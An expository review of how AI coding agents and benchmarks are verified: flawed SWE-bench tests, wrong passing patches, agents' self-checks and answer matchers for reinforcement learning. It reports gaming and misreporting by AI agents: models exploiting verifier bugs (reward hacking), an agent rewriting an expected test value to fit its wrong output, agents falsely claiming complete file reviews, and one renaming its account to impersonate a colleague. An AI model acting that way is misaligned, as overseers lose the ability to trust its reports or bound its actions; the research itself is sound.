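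The screening missed a lot. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published in February, the company went back to 138 problems that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any flaw they reported. At least 59.4% of the 138 problems had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions:

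- In 35.5%, the tests insisted on a detail of the implementation. One task asked for a diagram tool to read Python's type hints, and its tests tried to import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the description.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the description left out. One pull request had fixed three issues in a mathematical function, but the task described only one of them, so models fixed that one and failed the tests for the other two.
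- The remaining 5.1% had other flaws.

The 59.4% does not apply to all 500 problems, because the 138 were not a random sample. OpenAI picked problems that o3, a strong model, kept failing, and unfair tests are a common reason for such failures. The audit found about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the full set. The true share is probably higher, since o3 could have passed some unfair tests by choosing the expected name by chance. Even 16% is well above the earlier estimate of 5% to 10% from Epoch AI, a research organisation. The audit is poor evidence about lenient tests, because o3 would tend to pass them, which would keep those problems out of the sample.

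A model can also pass an unfair test if it memorized the original fix during training. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the reviewers considered almost impossible. In one, the model's reasoning recalled the software's release notes, which named a parameter that the tests required but the description did not explicitly ask for. A pass on such a task partly reflects what was in the training data. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a harder successor, SWE-bench Pro.

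In July OpenAI withdrew that recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* covers the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro. An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks, which two groups then reviewed separately. In the first group, a researcher working with AI agents that could run the code judged 200 tasks to be broken, or 27.4% of the whole set. In the second, software engineers, five to a task, found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

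This percentage refers to the whole set, although the close reviews didn't cover the 445 tasks that the filter let through. Leading models had reached a pass rate of 80.3%, so if only 70% of the tasks are sound, the models must have passed broken tasks that make up at least a tenth of the set. Some broken tasks have tests that cover too little, so an incomplete fix can pass. The engineers chose this as the main flaw in 9.4% of the tasks, but the agents did so in only 4.1%.

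People notice unfair tests more easily than lenient ones, because a surprising failure gives them a reason to investigate. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) lists 28 defects that its researchers found in their own tests for coding agents. They had first blamed the model in all but one case. Twenty-four of the defects were false rejections and two were false acceptances. Those counts probably understate the share of false acceptances, since few people investigate a pass they expected.

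### Passing patches that turn out to be wrong

Finding false acceptances requires re-examining work that has already passed. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) did this for patches from three coding tools on SWE-bench Verified. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original pull request changed, so they first ran the rest of each project's tests, and 7.8% of the previously passing patches failed.

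The researchers then had a language model write new tests to look for inputs on which a patch and the human fix behave differently. The tests found such inputs for 29.6% of the passing patches. Some differences are harmless, since two correct programs can format a message differently, so the researchers inspected 77 of these patches by hand and judged 28.6% of them certainly wrong. From this sample, they estimate that about 11% of all passing patches were wrong and that the tools' scores were about 6 percentage points too high.

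One of the wrong patches was for a geometry library that, in a certain mode, rejected ordinary points with an error about imaginary coordinates. The patch turned off the check in that mode. This removed the false error, but it also made the library accept points whose coordinates really were imaginary, a case the hidden tests didn't cover.

Later work applied stronger tests to far more patches. *UTBoost* (2025) used a language model to add tests, and identified 26 tasks in SWE-bench Verified whose tests were insufficient. The system in *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) first writes tests for relevant lines of code that the existing suite never runs. It then writes deliberately wrong patches that pass the existing tests. A majority vote of three model judgements decides whether each patch really is wrong, and the system adds tests that catch the wrong ones. The new suites rejected 2,184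 of 11,041 previously passing patches (19.8%) from the 30 leading agents. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place.

Some of the stronger tests were also flawed. When the researchers inspected the suites by hand, they found that in 53 of the 500 tasks the new tests required patches to match details of the human fix. They corrected those tests before calculating the figures above. Leaving out the 53 tasks still gives 1,683 rejected patches, or about 15%, so the result doesn't depend on the corrections.

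Whether a patch counts as wrong depends on what a programmer should have inferred from the issue. One issue asked for a change to how Django, a web framework, passes a password to a database program. Twenty-five patches passed the original tests but failed a new one in which the password was a number instead of text. Yu and colleagues count these patches as wrong because the human fix converts the password to text and the database program's launcher requires text. But their summary of the issue doesn't mention numeric passwords, and a reviewer in OpenAI's audit might have classed the new test as checking unstated behaviour.

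*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents* (2026) describes a more cautious way to add tests. Models from two families flagged patches that they judged to have passed wrongly, and each flag needed a counterexample, an input on which the patch misbehaves. The researchers turned the counterexamples into tests, and kept a test only if the human fix and every unflagged patch passed it. This produced 493 tests for 143 tasks. Even so, when two of the researchers judged 15 of the flagged patches without seeing the models' judgments, one found only 10 incorrect and the other only 12.

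Maintainers, the people who decide which changes join a software project's main version, usually want more from a patch than correct behaviour. In March, METR (2026), a non-profit that measures the abilities of AI models, had four maintainers from three SWE-bench projects review 296 AI-written patches for 95 issues. For comparison, they also reviewed 47 human fixes that the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers didn't know which patches came from AI, and they would have merged only 68% of the human fixes.

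After adjusting for that figure, METR found that maintainers would reject about half of the AI patches that had passed the tests. On average, the models' scores fell by 24 percentage points. Some patches failed to solve the issue or broke other code, while others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. The models also had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor would normally get comments and revise the patch. The study therefore doesn't establish that half of the passing patches were wrong, but it does show that passing the tests is a much lower standard than being ready to merge, even when the tests are fair.

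METR also had the maintainers review 31 patches that the tests had rejected, covering 27 issues. The maintainers found valid patches for only one issue. The sample is small and not random, but the result fits the idea that OpenAI's audit concentrated on the worst cases.

Some of the maintainers' judgement can go into the tests while people are still designing them. For *CWE-bench* (2026), a set of security repair tasks, the researchers had panels of AI agents examine patches and compared their opinions with the test results. People reviewed the disagreements, and the researchers used the findings to improve the tests. The published score comes from the tests alone, so the agents' opinions can affect it only through changes to the tests.

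### When the generator works on the score

The error rates above come mostly from models that tried to fix a problem and failed. A model can also raise its score by exploiting errors in the verifier instead of doing the task, which researchers call *reward hacking*. Many of the passes can then come from a gap in the verifier that ordinary mistakes would rarely hit, as with a bug in Lean's kernel. Training a model against a flawed verifier can make reward hacking worse.

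METR (2026) ran into this problem in June when it tried to measure the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this does not measure how long the model can keep running. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup.

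| How METR treated the cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

The attempts are the same in every row, and the counting rule alone changes the result more than twentyfold. METR normally counts cheating as failure. Setting that rule in advance at least prevents anyone from choosing the most flattering number afterwards.

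The standard rule's figure of 11.3 hours could be too low, because a model that cheated on a task might have been able to do it honestly. It could also be too high, because any cheating that METR failed to detect counts as a success. Leaving out the detected attempts avoids having to count them as either failures or successes, but it left no data for several of the long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement.

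Better tests would reduce the opportunities for cheating, but tests that examine only the finished code can't show how the model produced it. The verifier also needs the record of the attempt, and people have to decide in advance which methods are off limits. METR adds that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so a vague rule may contribute to the cheating.

### Learning the checks from labelled examples

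Writing good tests takes time, and for many tasks people find it easier to recognise a good output than to list what makes it good. *AutoPyVerifier* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) presents a system that starts from such judgements. Given model outputs with labels such as "correct" or "wrong", it searches for a small set of program checks that reproduces the labels.

A language model first proposes several sets of short Python functions, each of which checks one property and returns true or false. A rule combines the results, often by requiring every check to pass. The system runs each set on the labelled outputs and chooses one to revise by calculating

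priority = F1 + α√(log(1 + T) ÷ (1 + t)) − βn + γf.

F1 measures agreement with the labels, and reaches its maximum only if the set makes no false acceptances or false rejections. The second term favours sets the system has chosen less often, where T is the number of times it has chosen any set so far and t is the number of times it has chosen this one. The third term penalises a set for its number of functions, n. The last term adds a bonus (f = 1) if the set accepts more than half of the correct outputs and rejects more than half of the wrong ones. The researchers tuned the weights α, β and γ for each task.

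The language model then receives examples that the chosen set wrongly accepted or rejected, diagnoses the errors and writes up to three revised sets. After 20 rounds, the system returns the set that agrees best with the labels, preferring a smaller one when scores are close. The final sets contain one to six functions.

The researchers ran the search with five language models. The table gives F1, on a scale of 0 to 100, for the model that did best on each type of task. The search used answers from GPT-4.1, and the last column gives F1 for the same checks on answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

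| Task | First proposal | After the search | Other model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 38.8 | 80.1 | 74.8 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 47.4 | 79.6 | 78.7 |
| Using travel-booking tools (ComplexFuncBench) | 55.6 | 96.4 | 74.3 |
| Following exact instructions (IFBench) | 29.4 | 81.5 | 79.5 |

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka also gave the checks to GPT-4.1 as tools for examining its own drafts. Its accuracy rose from 34.7% to 51.7% on exact instructions, where a failed check shows what to change. On the other three tasks it rose by 1.6 to 6.6 points.

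These results somewhat overstate how well the method works. The scores after the search are the best of many runs, and they were measured on the same labelled outputs that guided the search. The last column is a better test because the answers come from a different model, but the problems are the same. Some checks also worked poorly on the other model's answers. The set that GPT-5.4 found for the travel tasks scored 85.1 on GPT-4.1's answers but 49.7 on the other model's, no better than GPT-5.4's first proposal.

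The starting point was also weak, since three of the five models began with an F1 score of 38.8 on the mathematics problems. If F1 is an average over correct and wrong answers, a verifier that rejected everything would get the same score.

### Whether learned checks still express a human decision

Accountants who write a rule that line items must sum to the total know why an invoice that fails it should not be paid. A label records only the verdict, so a search for checks that match the labels can pick any property that correlates with the verdict. One of the learned checks for programming fails any code that contains words such as "maybe" and "probably". Hesitant comments may well be more common in wrong programs, but nobody decided that they make a program wrong. The check would also become useless once a model learned to leave such comments out.

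The labels in these experiments came from the benchmarks' existing evaluation programs rather than from people, so the learned checks copy another automatic verifier, including its errors. The method would be more valuable where only human experts can provide the labels, but the experiments don't show how well it works there.

Many of the checks also depend on a language model, which extracts the fields they use, such as the final answer, from the output. One mathematics check compares the final answer with a "reference answer", which is another extracted field. The extraction prompt has no separate place for an answer key, so the reference may be the extracting model's own solution.

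People can read learned checks before using them, which is the strongest reason to treat these checks as planned verification. Someone who reviews the programming set could keep the check that the code is valid Python and delete the one about "maybe". The remaining checks would then express a human decision, much as tests drafted by a colleague do. Without that review, they are only a prediction of what people would decide.

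Even a small number of functions can take a long time to review. The set for exact instructions in the paper's appendix puts more than twenty separate rules into one long function, and a mistake in any of them could cause good work to be rejected. A reviewer would also want new problems with human labels, because reading a check is a poor way to measure how often it fails.

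## Agents that make up checks of their own work

When a coding agent has something that looks finished, it usually checks the work before stopping. It runs the program, opens the file it has just written or makes up a few tests, and then decides whether to continue. The agent improvises these checks, choosing the evidence, the expected result and when to stop, and usually nobody reviews those choices.

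### Replaying agents to their first solution

An agent's final success rate is a poor measure of its checks, since an agent can succeed by checking well or by getting the task right the first time. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* separates the two. The researchers ran ten models three times each on the 89 tasks of TerminalBench 2.1, where a model does a job by typing commands into a computer's terminal. The software that connected the models to the terminal did not tell them to check their work. The researchers then analysed each run in four steps:

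1. Three language models read the record of the run and located the command that first produced a complete solution.
2. They also classified the agent's first round of checks after that command as showing an error, showing no error or giving no usable result.
3. A program repeated the recorded commands on a fresh machine up to that point, which recreated the first solution.
4. The benchmark's official evaluator tested the recreated solution. The agent never saw this result.

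In one task, the model GLM-5.2 had to complete a proof that n + m = m + n in Coq, a proof checker similar to Lean. It filled in the missing steps and ran the compiler, which rejected one of them. The model changed that step and the proof compiled. In the study, this counts as a wrong first solution, a detected error and a successful repair.

The table gives the averages for all ten models. It also shows Qwen3.5-9B, which had the fewest correct first solutions, and GPT-5.5, one of the two models with the most.

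| Measure | Average | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First solutions that were correct | 31.93% | 12.02% | 49.24% |
| First solutions that the agent checked | 99.53% | 99.59% | 100% |
| Wrong solutions in which the checks exposed an error | 61.43% | 69.75% | 49.60% |
| Error signals that were right | 92.65% | 98.69% | 86.93% |
| Passed solutions that were correct | 51.52% | 29.75% | 64.21% |
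| Detected errors that the agent repaired | 49.36% | 23.65% | 75.46% |
| Final solutions that were correct | 57.34% | 26.60% | 78.65% |

So a pass from an agent's own checks was right only about half the time. This was largely because few of the first solutions were correct. The checks passed about 90% of the correct solutions and missed only about 39% of the wrong ones. With the same error rates and a generator that is right 70% of the time, a pass would be right about 85% of the time. Reported errors would be less reliable, with roughly 73% of them right instead of 93%, because fewer solutions would be wrong.

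GPT-5.5 shows the same effect. Its checks caught a smaller share of its own errors than the much weaker Qwen3.5-9B's checks did, but its solutions that passed were more than twice as likely to be correct, because half of its first solutions were already correct. A strong model's remaining mistakes are probably subtler, and if it overlooked a requirement while writing the code, it may well overlook it again when choosing what to test.

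These figures describe only the first round of checks. A run counted as a pass even if the agent had merely confirmed that a file existed, so a better check later could still have found the error. But an error counted as exposed if it was visible in the output, even if the agent missed it. The models that classified the runs got 77% to 87% of the labels right on 20 runs that people had reviewed. The official evaluator may also have flawed tests, like those in SWE-bench.

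Accuracy rose by 25.4 percentage points on average when agents kept working after their first solution, and by at least 14.6 points for every model. Multiplying the rates for each model suggests that about 18 or 19 of those points came from errors that the first checks exposed and the agent then repaired. The rest must have come mostly from later work on solutions that had passed their first checks. The study had no comparison group of agents that kept working without checking, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the checks themselves. The results still make a strong practical case for letting agents continue after they have a complete solution, though more than 40% of the final solutions were wrong.

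### Tests that repeat the programmer's mistake

Engineers use finite element analysis to calculate how an object bends, stretches or vibrates by dividing it into many small pieces. A program for this can run without crashing and still produce plausible but wrong numbers. Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, had six models write such programs for 17 tasks, five times each in two agent systems. The agents could run, test and revise their code before submitting it. An independent program then compared the results with those of a reference implementation.

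Of the 1,020 runs, 926 ended in a submission, and 249 of those submissions (27%) were wrong. The researchers had language models read the records of these failures and classify the weaknesses in the agents' own checks. One failure could involve several weaknesses.

| Weakness | Share of the 249 failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Too few kinds of case | 73.1% | GPT-5.6 Sol tested its program only on a perfect cube, and it failed on a distorted shape |
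| Checks too general to show correctness | 70.3% | GLM-5.2 relied on symmetry and similar properties that a wrong program can also have |
| Test and program share an error | 28.5% | Kimi K3 misread a material parameter and used the same misreading to calculate the expected results |
| Test changed to fit the output | 12.0% | Kimi K3 replaced a correct expected value with one that matched its wrong answer |
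| Code changed after the last test | 6.0% | GPT-5.6 Luna edited a formula after testing and submitted it unchecked |
| Tolerance too loose | 4.4% | GPT-5.6 Luna allowed an error so large that an answer of zero would have passed |

Most of these agents wrote tests that their wrong programs could pass, rather than ignoring failing tests. When a program and its tests share a misreading, the error is especially hard for the agent to find, because more tests built on the same misreading will also pass.

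The percentages don't show how much each weakness raises the risk of failure, because Hamdi and colleagues did not sort the successful runs. The agents in those runs may have tested just as thinly. The sorting was also difficult, with three models agreeing on the full set of labels in only 104 of the 249 cases and a fourth model deciding the rest.

A model that does a task well won't necessarily write good tests for it. In a separate experiment, 15 models wrote programs and tests without running anything. A test counted as successful only if it accepted the reference implementation and rejected deliberately faulty ones. Claude Fable 5.1 wrote the most correct programs (87.1%), but only 49.9% of its tests succeeded. GPT-6 Astra had the highest test success rate, at 82.6%.

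### Reviews that skipped some of the files

An agent may also report a check that it never made. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked twelve models to review collections of files, for example to audit the code of a billing service or vet a set of mathematical proofs. Each collection was small enough for the models to read in full. A program then used the record of each run to identify which files the agent had opened. It counted a file as opened if at least one line unique to that file had reached the agent.

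Even by this lenient standard, agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of these incomplete runs they claimed to have reviewed everything, and in another 27.5% they did not mention the gap. Over half of all runs therefore ended with a misleading report. A language model classified the reports, but the program measured coverage without using a model.

The researchers had also planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of them, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, 76.8%, but a reader of their reports would at least know that something was unchecked.

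These rates don't apply to agents' work in general. The experiment used only five collections, and Smyth and colleagues made them demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. The experiment does show why a supervisor should not treat an agent's account of its checks as evidence that the checks took place. The account also needs to be verified, which is easy in this case. A program can compare the list of files with the record of what the agent opened, and send the agent back to the ones it skipped. This would not ensure a good review, since even the agents that opened every file missed about a third of the planted defects, and in 17.8% of those runs they had read less than half of the lines.

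### Self-correction with and without outside feedback

Before today's coding agents existed, researchers were already studying whether models can correct themselves. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, review the answer and answer again, with no outside information, and found that accuracy fell. On school mathematics problems, GPT-4 went from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and 89.0% after two. On multiple-choice common-sense questions, GPT-3.5 fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one review, because it often abandoned a correct answer for another option that seemed relevant.

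Earlier papers had reported improvements, but Huang and colleagues point out that those experiments used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop. With that rule, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose to 84.3% on the mathematics problems and 89.7% on the multiple-choice questions. The rule prevents the model from changing a correct answer to a wrong one, and in a multiple-choice test it also reveals that the previous choice was wrong. It has little practical use, because anyone who already has the correct answers doesn't need the model.

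Subbarao Kambhampati describes a similar result in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024). In two studies from his lab, one on plans and one on problems with constraints, performance got worse when models verified their own answers. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2024), which he wrote with Stechly and Valmeekam, compares self-critique with a *sound* external verifier, meaning one that never accepts a wrong answer. For a plan, this could be a program that steps through the actions, confirming that each is possible and that the last one reaches the goal.

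Kambhampati proposes letting the model suggest solutions while a sound verifier criticizes them and certifies the final answer. He explains the earlier optimism by arguing that many claims about self-correction concerned tasks that depend on tacit knowledge. Nobody can write a sound verifier for those tasks, so it is easy to mistake a poor critic for a good one.

Terminal agents can run a program and read the error message, while the models of 2023 could consult only their own text. This probably explains much of why further work now improves agents' results when it made the earlier models' results worse, though today's models are also far more capable.

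### Training models to check themselves

Two experiments from 2026 suggest that models can learn to check work better. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, published that February, Chen, Wang and colleagues trained small models on mathematics problems in two ways. One version received rewards for correct solutions, and the other only for correctly judging whether its own solutions were right. The researchers then tested both on judging another model's solutions.

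| Model size | Before training | Trained to solve | Trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 45.58% | 45.95% | 62.31% |
| 3 billion parameters | 59.82% | 55.19% | 65.69% |
| 7 billion parameters | 64.46% | 68.84% | 69.50% |

Training to judge improved all three models' judgement. It also made them about as good at solving problems as training to solve did, with shorter reasoning. Chen and colleagues conclude that learning to solve problems does not improve self-verification. The results for the two smaller models support this, but the largest model's judgement improved almost as much from training to solve as from training to judge. Frontier models are far larger, and the experiment covered only mathematics.

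In the September paper on terminal agents, a small "student" model worked on a task until it had a complete solution, and then a stronger "teacher" model checked the solution and repaired it if necessary. The researchers kept only the successful runs and trained the student to imitate the teacher's part. Accuracy on TerminalBench rose from 26.6% to 36.3% for the smallest of three students and from 46.4% to 63.3% for the one that gained most. Students that instead learned from the teacher's complete runs improved less. They also lost between 6 and 26 points on SWE-bench Verified, while students trained on runs that began with their own solutions lost at most 2 points.

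Some of the gain came from better first solutions rather than better checking. The researchers broke down the gain by whether solutions became right or wrong after the first version, not by how many errors the checks caught. The trained agents finish with more correct work, but it is unclear whether a pass from their own checks deserves much more trust.

In both methods, models learned to check their own work from external verdicts, which came from verification that people had planned. In the February experiment, a program labeled each solution by comparing it with a reference answer. In September, the benchmark's evaluators determined which runs were kept.

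### What planning in advance adds

Agents already check nearly everything they finish, so people need a reason to plan checks as well. One reason is that a criterion settled in advance can't be adjusted later to fit the output. Kimi K3 did adjust a test to fit its output, but this problem appeared in only 12% of the failures that Hamdi and colleagues analysed. Poor coverage was far more common, and planning tests in advance doesn't always prevent it, since wrong patches have passed SWE-bench's tests.

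Control over the evidence is the strongest argument for planning verification in advance, because it addresses the most common failures in both studies. An agent that picks its own evidence may test only the easy cases, calculate the expected result from its own misreading, or leave files unopened. A planned verifier can require a test on a distorted shape, an expected result from an independent source, or a record that every file was opened.

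Evidence also helps only if whoever reads it has to act on it. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. In one run, an agent noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the results as verified.

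A language model also assessed the finished runs in the study for which safeguards could have addressed each error. It estimated that an independent judge reading the unused evidence could have addressed 74% of the errors, and that a task contract, which fixes the goal, the limits and the permitted actions at the start, could have addressed 67%. It rated a task contract as the most direct remedy in only 17 of the 95 cases. These judgments are untested, since nobody repeated the runs with the safeguards in place.

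People can also measure a planned verifier's error rates before relying on it, whereas an improvised check doesn't exist until the agent has done the task. Researchers can still measure an agent's checking in general, and 51.52% is a usable estimate for those ten agents on those tasks. But that average combines checks as strong as a proof checker with checks that only confirm a file exists, so it is little help in judging any particular pass. If a planned test accepts wrong outputs, someone can correct it and use the corrected test on every later output.

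Repeatability is a weaker argument for planning than it seems, because whether a verifier gives repeatable verdicts depends on whether it is a program or a model, and an agent can improvise a test that is a program too. Improvised checks vary because the agent writes different ones on each attempt. In the finite element study, Claude Opus 5 had an estimated 96.5% chance of solving a task at least once in three attempts, but only a 77.1% chance of solving it all three times. These figures don't show how much of the inconsistency came from the checks and how much from the programs being checked.

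The last advantage is that a person is answerable for the criteria. An accounts department can explain why an invoice may exceed its purchase order by 2%, and can change the figure if it causes trouble. Nobody decided that an answer of zero was acceptable in GPT-5.6 Luna's test. People can still write bad criteria, as they did with the unfair tests in SWE-bench, but OpenAI could audit those tests and publish their faults because they were the same for every model.

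### Errors that nobody foresaw

The main objection to planning is that people can only write checks for problems they anticipate. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* strengthens this objection by arguing that the most useful check often depends on the solution. In its opening example, an agent had to write a script that waits until a database is ready. The agent wrote its own code to split the database's address into parts. Before finishing, it tried an address that included a port number and found that its code mistook the host and port for the database's name. If the agent had used an existing library to read the address, there would have been little reason to test for that mistake. Someone planning tests in advance would have had to guess which approach the agent would take.

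Planned checks can cover some unforeseen behaviour if people write them broadly enough. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that worked in a simulated company and had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague and spent the next 81 turns waiting for a reply. Probably nobody would have written a rule against this exact sequence. But a list of permitted actions that left out changes to user accounts would have blocked the renaming, and a limit on waiting would have ended the run.

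Broad rules work better for actions than for results, because people can list what an agent may touch but not every way a program might be wrong. Improvised checks are valuable here, and the gain of 25.4 points shows how much agents can achieve when they keep working on a solution with whatever checks they think of. It makes sense to let agents improvise checks while they improve their work, and to use planned checks and direct supervision of a sample to decide whether to accept it. If an agent finds an input that breaks its own program, a person can add that input to the planned tests for the next version.

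### Agents ordered to test their own work

Many systems combine planned and improvised checks. One way to judge how much of a check people planned is to look at which parts they decided before the output existed.

| Arrangement | Settled in advance | Left to the agents |
|---|---|---|
| The agent must run code before submitting | The latest run must end without an error | What to test and what result to expect |
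| A separate agent tests the program | The specification, and the rule that every current test must pass | The tests, including whether to rewrite or remove them |
| The agent follows instructions for checking | What counts as good evidence | The particular checks |
| A person approves the agent's tests before it writes the program | The approved tests | How to pass them, and any extra checks |

One of the two systems in the finite element study used the first arrangement. The system instructed the agent to write and run tests, and its software rejected a submission unless the latest run had ended without an error. Of the 501 submissions made under this rule, 146 (29%) were wrong. The rule forced the agents to run something, but a program can finish without an error and still calculate the wrong thing. The software also didn't require agents to submit the same code they had tested. This system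 accounted for 14 of the 15 cases in which an agent changed its program after the last test, and automatically comparing the tested and submitted versions would have prevented them.

Hamdi and colleagues also tried a separate tester. One model wrote the program, and another wrote tests from the specification without seeing the source code and decided when to submit. In one run, Claude Fable 5.1's first program for a rubber-like material matched a known exact solution almost perfectly. GPT-6 Astra then tested it by moving every point on the boundary by the same amount. The point inside should have moved by that amount too, but it did not, and Fable traced the fault to a wrong derivative. Astra made up this test during the task, but the expected result came from physics, not from Fable's code.

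When Astra wrote the programs and Fable tested them, 79 of 85 submissions were correct, compared with about 70 when Astra wrote programs in one go without running them. When the models swapped roles, 75 were correct, compared with 74 for Fable alone. The researchers did not test either model as a single agent that could run and revise its own code, so they can't separate the benefit of a second model from that of running the code.

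In the September training experiment, the researchers gave the teacher detailed instructions for checking while they collected examples. The teacher was to derive the requirements from the original task and ignore evidence from before the last change to the solution. It was not to calculate an expected result from the program under test, or weaken a requirement so that a check would pass. These rules address several of the weaknesses in the finite element study without specifying any particular test. The agent may not follow them, so a supervisor who wants to rely on them has to verify the record of the run.

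When a person approves the agent's tests before it starts programming, those tests become planned verification, as learned checks do after human review. The person has to look for missing cases and wrong expected results, which can take far less time than reading the finished program. The software must also keep the agent from editing the approved tests. Any other tests the agent writes may help it find mistakes, but passing them still only shows that the work meets the agent's own standards.

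## Answer checkers that train a model

A verifier can help train a model as well as judge a finished one. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), a model attempts many problems, a verifier checks each answer, and training makes the accepted answers more likely. People supply the correct answers and the rules for matching them, and may then read almost none of what the model writes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, traces the name to the training recipe of the model Tülu 3 and the method's popularity to the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

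When a verifier used in training accepts a wrong answer, the model becomes more likely to give similar answers. Accepting a wrong patch in a benchmark such as SWE-bench inflates the model's score but doesn't change the model.

### One step of training

Many RLVR systems use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a close variant. For each problem, a training step has four parts:

1. The model writes several answers to the same problem, for example four or eight.
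2. The verifier compares each final answer with the stored one and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.
3. The training software turns each reward into an *advantage*, which is (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation.
4. It adjusts the model so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose the stored answer is 1/3 and the model's four answers are 1/3, 12/36, 1/4 and 3. The table shows the advantages computed from correct verdicts, from a rule-based matcher that rejects 12/36 because its text differs from 1/3, and from a model-based verifier that accepts 12/36 but also wrongly accepts 1/4.

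| Answer | Correct verdicts | Matcher rejects 12/36 | Model accepts 1/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | +1.00 | +1.73 | +0.58 |
| 12/36 | +1.00 | −0.58 | +0.58 |
| 1/4 | −1.00 | −0.58 | +0.58 |
| 3 | −1.00 | −0.58 | −1.73 |

The matcher's false rejection pushes the model away from a correct answer, but the only answer the matcher reinforces is correct. The model-based verifier's false acceptance reinforces a wrong answer as strongly as the right ones. If all four answers get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. This happens when a problem is far too easy or too hard, or when the verifier wrongly rejects every correct answer.

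In both cases the verifier checks only the final answer, so a model that reaches 1/3 through two mistakes that cancel out gets the full reward. Gupta and Joshi note that this counts as a false acceptance only if the designer wanted valid reasoning as well as a correct result, so people have to decide in the specification whether the reasoning must be valid.

### How rule-based matchers fail

A rule-based matcher extracts the final answer from the model's text, tidies it and compares it with the stored answer. Simple matchers compare characters, while others parse both answers as mathematics and test whether they are equal. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) audited four widely used matchers by rewriting 4,990 stored answers in ways that can't change their value, such as adding a space or leaving a fraction unreduced. Any rejection of a rewritten answer must be an error, so nobody has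 to judge individual cases. The audit collected 307,420 verdicts, including some on deliberately wrong answers.

| Matcher | Rewritten answers accepted | Answers that got a verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Text normaliser from the DeepSeek-Math project | 95.2% | 100% |
| Three-stage comparison (text, then number, then algebra) | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| Math-Verify, set to read LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas | 79.9% | 100% |
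| Math-Verify, set to read plain expressions | 53.8% | 100% |

Most of the errors had little to do with mathematics. Spaces and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures of Math-Verify's LaTeX setting, which could accept an expression but reject it with a full stop added. The LaTeX setting accepted all 2,062 unreduced fractions, so it would have accepted 12/36. The three-stage comparison was right whenever it gave a verdict, but it crashed on all of those fractions. A crash counts as "undecided", but if the training software records it as a reward of 0, training still pushes the model away from a correct answer.

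The same matcher also accepted some wrong answers. It treats two numbers as equal if they differ by no more than 0.01% of the stored answer, so it rejected every off-by-one answer when the stored answer was below 10,000 and accepted every one when it was 10,000 or more. The average false acceptance rate for off-by-one answers was 16.0%, which does not reflect the rate in either range. A tolerance like this makes sense for measurements but not for counting problems, where 10,001 is wrong if the correct answer is 10,000.

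Models don't use every rewriting equally often, so Xin's percentages are not false rejection rates for training. The comparison is also slightly uneven, since Xin scored each matcher only on the kinds of answer it is meant to handle. About 40% of the stored answers were artificial, but leaving them out gives a similar range, from 57.5% to 88.3%.

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, measured how often three rule-based matchers misjudged model-written answers to problems from four mathematics training sets. They used GPT-4o's verdicts as reference labels, after confirming on 1,000 examples that it agreed closely with human annotators. More than 99% of the answers the matchers accepted were correct, but the matchers rejected 14% of correct answers on average. They rejected about 22% on the hardest set and more than 40% on a set of general science questions. False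 rejections were more common for stronger models, probably because these models solve problems whose answers have many valid forms.

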